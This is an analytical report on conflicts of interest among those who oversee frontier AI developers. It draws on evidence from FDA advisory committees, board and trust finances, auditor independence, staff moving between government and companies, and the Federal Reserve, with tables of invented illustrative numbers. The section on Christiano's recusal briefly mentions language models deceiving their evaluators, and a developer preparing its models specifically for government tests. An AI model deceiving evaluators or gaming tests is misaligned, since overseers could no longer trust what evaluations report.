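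A second test gave a clearer result for competitor ties. For each meeting, Ackerley and colleagues used the share of untied members who voted yes as the chance that a tied member would do the same. They then simulated how many yes votes tied members would cast in total at those rates. For members with competitor ties, they expected 82.5 yes votes and almost certainly no more than 93, but these members cast 95. The puzzling result therefore also appeared in a larger sample, which makes a general attitude to industry a more plausible explanation.

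The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) examined 5,719 votes at 316 meetings from 1997 to 2012. Experts with a conflict of interest voted for approval 64.2 percent of the time, against 62.6 percent for other experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute had a possible conflict of interest itself, because its board of overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. But its results are close to those of the FDA's consultants, and Lurie and colleagues, who wanted stricter rules, also found only a weak effect.

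Much of the apparent disagreement with Pham-Kanter may come from how a tie is defined. In the Searle data for 2002 to 2012, 89.1 percent of conflicts involved a competitor and 24.5 percent involved the sponsor, with some involving both, so at most 10.9 percent involved the sponsor alone. If Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 applied to that group, its approval rate would rise from 62.6 to about 71 percent, but the average for all conflicted members would rise by only about one percentage point, close to the gap the Searle study found. Counting all ties together can therefore hide most of a real effect in a small group.

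Small samples also make results hard to interpret. On the panels for stomach and bowel drugs, Khan and colleagues found no significant association between sponsor ties and votes, with an odds ratio of 1.18. Only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with such ties, so the plausible range was wide, from 0.56 to 2.39. The result is compatible with no bias, with Pham-Kanter's estimate, and with a bias against the sponsor.

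The official categories can also leave out important meetings. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues report these figures but point out that their method would have excluded the meeting, because the FDA did not classify it as one about a specific product. One meeting cannot establish a general pattern, but this one shows that financial ties can coincide with a changed outcome.

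*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a 2026 review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. That fairly describes the studies as a group, but the effects of some kinds of tie may be less uncertain than those of others.

### Conflicted members are often better experts

Drug companies and the FDA want advice from the same people. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) built an index of expertise for 124 standing members from their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on the index, and those without averaged 0.31. The median amount of money at stake was $14,500, and expertise was unrelated to the amount. Publication counts are a rough measure,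 since researchers in some fields publish far more than in others, but the difference is in the expected direction.

This overlap can hide a bias. Suppose a tie adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of voting yes, but leading experts are 20 points less likely than other members to vote yes because they notice more problems. Suppose also that leading experts make up 80 percent of tied members and 30 percent of untied members. With invented numbers, the results could be:

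| Group | Yes votes by leading experts | Yes votes by other members | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with a tie | 55% | 75% | 59% |
| Members without a tie | 45% | 65% | 59% |

The two averages are identical even though a financial tie affects everyone who has one, so a researcher who did not measure expertise would find no bias. If leading experts were instead easier to persuade, that researcher would overestimate the bias.

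In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak but consistent positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, the relation was negative and statistically significant, possibly because that definition includes many prominent researchers with loose links to several companies and so partly measures prominence. Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, including their level of expertise, drove their votes. In an earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, they also pointed to links with advocacy groups, which could push a member towards or against approval.

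Camara and Kyle, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, try to measure skill and bias separately, much as Danielle Li did for research grants. They collected each member's age, degrees, fields and publications, and identified ties from disclosures in members' own papers and from reports to the government. Members with industry ties published more and won more federal research grants. They then fitted a statistical model of members' votes to estimate each person's skill and the bias that goes with a tie. In this model, members with ties were more skilled and more likely to vote for the drug, but removing the ties would change the probability of a yes vote only slightly.

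This result depends on how well the model describes the way members decide, and nobody can check directly which votes were correct. But it fits the other evidence. The same people seem to bring committees both a real bias and useful knowledge, and the bias is small on average.

### What happens without the conflicted members

Three studies deleted the votes of conflicted members and counted again.

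| Study | Meetings | Outcomes that would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 on specific products, 2001–2004 | None |
| Ackerley and colleagues (2009) | 139 with at least one conflict, 2001–2008 | 7, of which 6 involved a tied vote and 1 went from approval to rejection |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute | 316, 1997–2012 | 5, of which 4 involved a tied vote and 1 went from rejection to approval |

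The one approval that became a rejection in the 2009 study was for the use of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, in young children. The committee had voted 9 to 6 that the benefits would exceed the risks. Such changes are rare, and not all of them turn an approval into a rejection.

Vote margins show little sign of bias when unanimous meetings are excluded. Lurie and colleagues found that removing the conflicted votes made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. But removing anyone's vote reduces the margin when a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug. Ackerley and colleagues excluded unanimous meetings and found that removing the votes of members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

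Deleting the conflicted members' votes also leaves the rest of the meeting unchanged. Those members had already spoken and may have persuaded others. If the FDA had excluded them, it would have invited replacements, who might have voted either way.

A 2007 law provides a more realistic test. Congress limited the number of waivers, and the FDA lowered the largest financial interest it would accept from $100,000 to $50,000. On the stomach and bowel panels, the share of votes by conflicted members fell from about a third in 2001–2005 to 8 percent in the next five years. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then dropped sharply and that votes for approval rose, though most supporters of the law presumably expected them to fall.

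The less expert replacements may have been easier to convince. But other things changed at about the same time, including the share of new drugs the FDA sent to a committee, which fell from about half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to AJMC. A different selection of drugs could change the approval rate even if members judged as before. Cooper and Golec's result is therefore better evidence that excluding members with financial ties reduces expertise than that it causes more approvals. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees Health Expertise at Risk Public Trust in Decline* reports that in 2025 the FDA's leaders said they wanted to stop asking outside experts to vote on individual drugs, so further evidence may be slow to arrive.

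Researchers disagree about whether committees can exclude members with conflicts without losing expertise. In 2007 Ackerley and colleagues looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers and found 70 people with similar or better scores for expertise. But many of them would also have needed waivers, and the researchers did not ask whether any were willing to serve. They called the prospect of a committee without conflicts "speculative". Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied had already kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent. Both could be right, since a common disease has many more specialists than a rare one. Frontier AI is closer to the rare disease because it has a small pool of experts.

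### Patient and consumer representatives

Patient and consumer representatives seldom have personal contracts with drug companies, but they may help run charities that depend on a drug company for money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced these indirect ties at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. They searched for advocacy groups that each representative led or was regularly active in, then checked which companies had given those groups money in the same year.

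At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 10.7 percent of meetings, the funding came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The rates varied greatly between committees. On the committee for nervous system drugs, a consumer representative was active in a group with drug company funding at 88.9 percent of meetings. Only 39 people filled the consumer seat across all the committees, so a few who served often could account for that figure.

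The true rates are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as unfunded when they could not find its donors. Many of the links also went unmentioned at the meetings. The FDA's disclosure form covers them under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 percent of the form. The agency may know about more ties than the public does, since it can authorise members with such ties to take part and has never published those authorisations. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had not finalised its guidance on identifying financial conflicts and did not explain publicly how it reaches its decisions.

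Unlike Kanter and Mankowitz, the Searle Civil Justice Institute studied votes. It found that the gap between members with and without conflicts was larger for representatives than for experts. Patient representatives with a conflict voted for approval 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.2 percent for those without. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69.0 and 55.9 percent. Chance would produce gaps this large about 8 percent of the time, and representatives accounted for only 6 percent of all conflicts, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It also concerns direct financial ties, which may work differently from donations to a charity.

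A patient group may want a new drug approved regardless of who funds the group, particularly if its members have no other treatment. Companies then have good reason to fund groups that already agree with them. Even if the money changes nobody's opinion, it can affect which groups have the staff and reputation to supply a representative. An authority that wants to appoint an independent patient should therefore ask about the finances of the candidate's organisation as well as the candidate's own.

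### People who influence a committee without voting

The strongest association in this literature is among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to praise the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. A newer study of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023 found a smaller difference. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest* reports that 82 percent of the speakers supported approval and 43 percent disclosed a conflict. Those with a conflict were 11 percent more likely to support the drug, which works out to an odds ratio of roughly 2.

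Nobody screens these speakers for ties as the FDA screens members, and sponsors can help choose who comes. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. A company has an obvious reason to fly in a patient who did well on its drug, so the association probably reflects the choice of speaker as much as any change of opinion. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99 percent supported approval. Their accounts may be honest and still mislead the committee about how patients in general fare.

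Sponsors can also help write the briefing documents that committee members read. According to the consumer group CSPI (2024), the FDA and the drug company Biogen prepared a joint briefing document for the committee reviewing aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The agency had given Biogen the draft text of its own review. The committee opposed the drug anyway, so one-sided papers do not guarantee a favourable vote, but a rule about members' shareholdings would not stop sponsors from influencing what members read.

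### Which ties matter most

Advising only the sponsor has the strongest link to how members vote, followed by owning part of only the sponsor or speaking only for it. Research funding from several companies seems to matter much less. At the symposium that AJMC covered, Kanter said that members who did research for several competitors voted no differently from members without ties. Someone who works with many companies loses little by disappointing one of them, and may know more about the alternatives.

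Rules based only on dollar amounts can miss the difference between ties to the sponsor alone and ties to several firms. A $50,000 limit would allow a member who earns $5,000 a year advising the sponsor, but exclude one with more than $50,000 in interests spread across several firms. It makes more sense to exclude people who advise or have a stake in only the company under review, and to judge other ties by how hard the person would be to replace.

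One member's financial tie affects the outcome more on a smaller committee. Suppose each member has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, and a tie raises one member's chance to 83 percent. The chance of a majority for approval then rises from 50 to 57.5 percent on a committee of 13, and to 62 percent on a committee of five, which is probably the current size of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

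The drug evidence applies best to outside experts who advise, or hold shares in, only the developer whose AI model is under review. It applies much less well to the developer's employees, because a drug sponsor's own staff do not vote on its drugs. An employee on a company's internal safety committee has a larger and more exclusive stake than almost anyone in these studies, so the small average bias on drug committees is little reason to expect a similarly small bias on a committee made up mainly of employees.

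## Ties between AI companies and those who judge them

People who judge AI companies can have the same kinds of ties to those companies that drug advisers have to drug makers. AI safety is a small field whose members have worked, invested and sometimes lived together, so they can also have ties that rules written for doctors may not cover.

### Eight kinds of tie

Some of the largest financial stakes come from shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on Anthropic's board, and Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the price in November's public offering as $83, which makes each holding worth nearly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

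Directors who are not founders can acquire a stake in the company through their pay. Anthropic explained in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to bring their incentives closer to stockholders'. But a safety committee member who is paid in shares gains from growth that the committee might need to slow.

A member may also run a business that buys from the developer or competes with it. Adam D'Angelo, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers and competes with ChatGPT for users. It is hard to say how this would influence him, since a customer wants better models soon and a competitor might welcome a delay. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests and protects AI models, so developers are its natural customers.

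Past and future jobs can also tie officials to AI companies. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before he evaluated frontier models for the US government. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US testing institute when it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and joined Anthropic the following year. She may have treated both companies fairly, but an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it.

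Many of the academics whom a government would want on an expert panel receive research grants from AI companies. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Companies also give researchers computing credits, which let them run the companies' models for free and are easier to overlook than grants. METR, one of the outside assessors in OpenAI's pilot, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free access and credits. Without them, some of its tests would be very expensive.

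Shared funders can connect organisations that have no contract with each other. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute has outside experts assign the grades, which reduces the influence a founder could have over them.

This kind of tie will probably become more common. Bilanz reports that Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund that can give money to nonprofits. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes "enormous riches" about to reach nonprofits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities already hold Anthropic shares for which Dario Amodei casts the votes. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant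 has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if nobody at the company asks it to.

In 2017, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant's web page that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were then researchers at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In 2024, Christiano was named head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models from both companies.

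Existing rules catch some of these ties better than others.

| Tie | Rule that can catch it | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Bans on holding stock; US conflict-of-interest law | Shares in another company that owns part of the developer |
| Director's pay | Disclosure by listed companies | Effects on judgement, since stock exchanges treat ordinary directors' fees as compatible with independence |
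| Customer or competitor | US conflict law, which covers an employer's interests; stock exchange limits on payments | Payments that are small for the developer but large for the member's business |
| Past employment | US impartiality rules, normally for one year | Loyalties and grudges that last longer |
| Hoped-for employment | US conflict law, once talks about a job begin | Hopes before anyone makes an approach |
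| Research grants and computing credits | Disclosure forms | Credits that nobody counts as income; grants to close colleagues |
| Shared funders | Disclosure forms, occasionally | Most cases |
| Close friendship | US rules on the appearance of bias | Friendships that a member does not report |

The stock exchange limits are loose for a large developer. On Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, an executive of a customer cannot count as an independent director if the customer's payments exceed 5 percent of the developer's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and 5 percent of a year's revenue at that rate is about $3.4 billion. An executive whose company spent $1 billion a year on Claude could pass this test, though the board must also consider whether the relationship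 would interfere with the director's judgement.

The federal rules apply to people who work for or advise the government, and the exchange's rules apply to directors. Neither set covers a developer's internal safety committee, whose members depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares.

### The finances of Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic tried to ensure that the trustees who choose most of its directors have no financial reason to favour growth over safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and the trust's single share as having no economic rights. In the 2023 version, according to Morley and colleagues, the trust's shares carried a very small financial claim. Trustees may not hold company stock directly, and when Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trustees hold no equity in the company.

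A ban on direct holdings still allows indirect ones. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so Amazon's stake was worth about $205 billion. If Amazon were worth $3 trillion, about 7 percent of its value would come from Anthropic. A trustee with $1 million of Amazon stock would then indirectly hold about $68,000 of Anthropic, more than the $50,000 limit that the FDA adopted for its drug advisers. Most people with retirement savings own some Amazon shares through a fund, usually in much smaller amounts, so a sensible rule would limit indirect holdings rather than ban them.

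A fixed fee doesn't tie trustees' pay to the share price, but a generous one could make them reluctant to lose their seats, which their colleagues must renew every year. The size of the fee therefore matters, as does whether the company can change it. The trust does not have to make any public filings, loops points out, so outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses or is obliged to disclose about it.

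The trustees' other jobs could matter more than either. Neil Buddy Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank, and both organisations rely on donors. The Public Benefit Fund and Anthropic's founders are about to become some of the world's largest donors. A trustee whose organisation took their money would still comply with a ban on holding stock. Anthropic could bar grants to trustees' employers, though that might cost a health charity a large sum for reasons unrelated to its work.

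Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, people with very large financial stakes in the company can overrule trustees who have none, and no rule about the trustees' finances can change that.

### The foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors make up the Safety and Security Committee, has much of its wealth in the company the committee oversees. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation's stake was about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on medical research and its other causes.

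The directors would not lose this money themselves, so a check of their personal finances would find nothing. But people who join a charity's board usually care about what it can do, and a director might sincerely think that a slightly risky release was worth another billion dollars for curing diseases. The foundation could reduce this pressure by appointing some safety committee members who play no part in grant-making. Selling its stake would reduce the pressure further, but might weaken the foundation's control over the company.

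Delaware's attorney general obtained a partial remedy during the reorganisation. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This gives a cautious director a good answer to colleagues who complain about lost revenue. The rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe a director's motives, but written reasons for each decision would at least give the attorney general something to examine.

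### How US advisory committees handle a conflict

US government advisory committees have a more developed procedure. GAO describes how it works at the FDA:

1. FDA staff settle the topic of a meeting and the expertise it needs.
2. Each member fills in a confidential form listing current financial interests linked to the topic, such as investments, contracts and grants. The form covers spouses, dependent children and business partners, and asks about other relationships that might raise doubts.
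3. Ethics staff look for a financial conflict or an "appearance issue", meaning a tie that could make a reasonable person question the member's impartiality.
4. If they find either, the member may withdraw voluntarily or the FDA may require it. This is recusal, and the agency can look for a replacement.
5. The FDA can instead let the member take part. A financial conflict requires a waiver, which the agency can grant if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. An appearance issue requires an authorisation, for which the government's interest in having the member must outweigh the doubts about impartiality.
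6. The FDA publishes any waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. It does not publish authorisations, because government ethics rules generally prohibit that.

The US Government Accountability Office examined the 17 meetings that the FDA's two opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations, and its conflict-of-interest reviews led to 15 recusals (about 3 percent of invitations), one waiver and seven authorisations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The stock made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments, excluding property, and the FDA considered the member's expertise necessary.

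Few recusals may mean that few members had ties, but the FDA may also have avoided inviting people whose ties it already knew about. Practice also varied between committees. The cancer drug committee alone received 24 waivers in a similar period, while the opioid committees received seven permissions that the public could not see and one that it could. Some of the ties most relevant to AI, such as friendship with a company's leaders, would normally need an authorisation, so an AI body that copied the FDA's procedure exactly would keep those decisions secret.

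The FDA once published a ten-step method for deciding what counts as a financial conflict. It withdrew the method in 2019 to update it and had not released a replacement by March 2026. GAO noted that more than 13 years had passed since Congress required new guidance. Without published criteria, nobody outside the agency can check whether it treats members with similar ties alike.

Disclosure alone may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar after hearing from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from reviewing the safety of an AI system, but the result is a reason to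 treat disclosure as a first step and not as a substitute for the later ones.

Recusal is harder for a small board than for the FDA, which can invite a temporary member. If D'Angelo and Kolter both withdrew from a matter that affected their businesses, OpenAI's committee would probably have three members left. A company could appoint alternates in advance.

### Christiano's two posts

Christiano is still an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he is recused there from matters involving OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced that his recusal also applies to "all model evaluations", including those of models from Anthropic, Google and every other developer.

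There are good reasons for this breadth. Federal conflict law treats the finances of an organisation where an official is a director as if they were the official's own. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on how OpenAI performs against its rivals, so a harsh report on a rival's model could benefit the foundation. Christiano would also see confidential details of rivals' unreleased models. Those companies might share less with the government if a competitor's director could read what they submitted, even if they trusted him.

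Christiano's earlier job at OpenAI probably would not have required him to recuse himself. The federal impartiality rule normally covers a former employer for one year, and he had left OpenAI about three years before he joined the government.

The recusal has a drawback, however, because very few people in government know as much as Christiano does about how language models might deceive their evaluators. A testing team with four such experts would lose a quarter of them if one were recused, at a time when companies are releasing models every few weeks. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible within a year could reasonably argue that the government needs Christiano's help more than it needs to avoid the appearance of bias, and the waiver rules allow for this argument.

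A narrower arrangement might recover some of what the government loses. Christiano could train evaluators and answer written questions about methods, with the questions and answers kept on file, without ever seeing a rival's results. This would still carry some risk, because an adviser who knows where OpenAI's models are weak could influence which weaknesses the government tests for. But the risk seems small compared with the benefit, especially if other experts review the final tests.

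The announced recusals cover only Christiano's government work. Neither the foundation, in its announcement, nor Christiano, in his personal statement, said whether he would step aside at OpenAI when the committee discusses the government's tests. His knowledge of how those tests work could help OpenAI make its models safer, but it could also help the company prepare specifically for the tests. A matching recusal at OpenAI would be easy to add and would do little to disrupt the committee's work.

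### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, adding another group of judges. Each company will hire its own, as Stan reports. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks.

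Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits of this kind and could gain business from stricter standards, but the gap in the accord is real. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, meet minimum qualifications and have their work independently reviewed. These proposals are sensible, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' ties to the companies they audit can matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, the researchers moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a system in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated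 a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the researchers measured the figure at 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so they were evidently able to report honestly when they had a reason to.

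The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Repeated measurements may be the easiest of these to copy for AI. If a second team reran one test in five, chosen at random, an auditor who misreported five tests would have a 67 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). A government testing institute could do this with the access it already has to some models.

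Central payment is also practical. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust instead of paying the members directly, and the six companies could pay auditors through a similar pool. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can audit a frontier model and some have ties to several developers. An independent administrator could choose at random from the qualified firms that have no serious conflict with the company being audited.

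AI audits would probably not work as well as the reformed audits in Gujarat, for two reasons. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI company's controls are adequate. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could shut down a plant, whereas the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Better audits might therefore make the reports more honest but change the companies' behavior less than they did in Gujarat.

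### Staff who move between companies and government

No figures on staff movement have been published, so the evidence consists of individual moves like those of Christiano and Kelly. US law does not stop officials from joining AI companies, but it permanently bars them from representing a new employer to the government on specific matters they handled. Senior officials also generally may not lobby their old agency during a one-year cooling-off period.

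Britain has relied more on advice to manage these ties. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI testing institute, and in 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office, but it could not enforce this.

Research on other agencies shows that the hope of a later job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms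 had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show future employers their skill.

Both patterns seem possible at an AI testing institute. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a model can attract a job offer from its developer, much as a prosecutor can by winning cases. An official who decides how strongly to word a warning, or whether to publish it, is more like the patent examiner, because a lenient decision helps the company directly. An institute could therefore let its testers move to AI companies fairly freely and put stricter limits on the few people who sign its reports.

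Cooling-off periods also affect who is willing to work in government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied the salary level above which US federal officials face a one-year cooling-off period. Salaries cluster just below it, which suggests that some officials gave up a pay rise to avoid the restriction. This does not show that the rule improves officials' decisions.

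A long ban on joining AI companies would probably deter the people the institutes most need, since researchers could lose much of their useful knowledge in two years away from frontier models. A rule against working on a company's models while discussing a job there would deter them much less, as would requiring senior officials to wait a few months on full pay before joining a company whose models the institute has recently tested.

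## How members differ in their view of risk

Two committee members with no ties to the developer can read the same test results and still vote differently. They may differ in their risk estimates, the probability each gives to serious harm. They may also differ in risk tolerance, the highest probability of serious harm at which each would still approve a release. The votes alone don't show which difference is responsible. A member who puts the risk at 8 percent and would accept 5 percent might vote yes once stronger safeguards lowered the estimate. If a member puts the risk at 2 percent but would accept only 1 percent, that member may already agree with colleagues about the safeguards and disagree with them about how bad the harm would be.

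### A limit worked out from benefits and losses

Suppose a release brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes serious harm, while refusing brings neither. If *p* is the probability of harm, releasing is better on average when:

*(1 − p)B − pL > 0, which is the same as p < B / (B + L)*

A member's limit then depends only on how large the loss is compared with the benefit. Two members who agree completely about the probability can end up on opposite sides:

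| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | 4% | 4% |
| Loss compared with benefit | 19 times | 99 times |
| Limit, *B / (B + L)* | 1/20 = 5% | 1/100 = 1% |
| Average value of releasing, with the benefit as 1 | 0.96 − 0.76 = +0.20 | 0.96 − 3.96 = −3.00 |
| Vote | Approve | Refuse |

More testing might change the 4 percent, but it can't show which member has weighed the loss correctly.

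Published estimates cannot be used directly in this formula. Paul Christiano's 4 percent, for example, was his estimate of the chance of losing control of AI anywhere in the world within a year. A committee needs to know how much one release adds to the danger, which is probably much smaller and harder to estimate.

The formula also treats refusal as safe, but a rival may release a similar model anyway. If refusing leaves a probability *q* of the same harm, and the company's own release would remove that danger by taking the rival's place, the limit rises to (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*). With *q* at 3.5 percent, the second member's limit rises from 1 percent to about 4.5 percent, and the member votes yes instead of no. But the company's release often won't stop the rival's. In that case it adds a second risk, and the limit stays close to 1 percent. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers'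 Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that no developer can realistically hold a model back while competitors release theirs. If every company reasons this way, they may all release models that each would have preferred nobody to release.

Waiting is a third option, but it delays the benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts in which rapid progress prevents over a million deaths from disease and adds ten years to life expectancy. Delaying one model by a few months would postpone only a small part of that. A delay is worthwhile when the fall in risk, multiplied by (*B* + *L*), exceeds the benefit lost by waiting. If three more months of work cut the risk from 4 to 3 percent, even the first member, who would approve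 today, should prefer to wait unless the delay would lose more than a fifth of the whole benefit.

### Central bankers and the inflation they lived through

The best evidence that background shapes a committee member's view of risk comes from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) studied its members since 1951 and found that the inflation they had lived through helped to predict their votes. The details here are from the 2017 working paper of the same title, which covers 7,350 votes at 659 meetings up to January 2014.

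For each member at each meeting, the researchers took the record of US inflation since the member's birth and worked out what someone who had learned only from those years would predict. Leaving out some terms for the seasons, this imaginary forecaster assumes that:

*next quarter's inflation = α + φ × this quarter's inflation + a surprise*

The forecaster re-estimates α and φ every quarter. Each new surprise gets a weight inversely proportional to the person's age, so a 40-year-old gives it 1.75 times the weight that a 70-year-old does. Recent years also count for more than childhood, by an amount that depends on a single number the researchers took from earlier work on ordinary consumers. The result is more convincing because they didn't choose that number to fit the committee's votes.

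Members at the same meeting typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points of inflation on this measure. Yet a difference of that size was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly a third, in the chance of a dissent in favour of higher rates, from a base of 4 percent. The chance of a dissent in favour of lower rates fell by about a third. Malmendier and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, political party and whether the member was a governor or a regional president.

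Members whose life experience would lead them to expect higher inflation also used tougher language about it in speeches. The committee's average experience also helped to explain the interest rate. By a rough calculation, if members had relied only on their staff's forecasts, the rate would often have been half a percentage point to a full point lower in the 2000s, but about the same in the late 1980s and 1990s.

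People who have suffered from inflation may tolerate it less, but Malmendier and colleagues think members differ mostly in their estimates of it, because the same pattern appears in the inflation forecasts that members submitted for reports to Congress. Members gave a weight of about 37 percent to their personal experience in those forecasts, even though they had excellent data and a large staff.

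Henry Wallich's experience was too extreme for the model. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s as a child. As a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, he dissented 26 times by the researchers' count, 24 of them in favor of higher interest rates.

Nobody on an AI committee has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the comparison with central bankers is a loose one, but members have experienced the pace of AI progress. One researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the leading companies remember what systems could do two and four years earlier, along with the arguments about their limits that turned out to be false. Academics in the same interviews pointed to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Both groups may be giving extra weight to the history they saw for themselves, as the central bankers did.

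### Scientists' employers and fields

Toxicologists who work for industry see chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government do. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic reported this in 1992 after surveying 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, is a shorter account of the same research.

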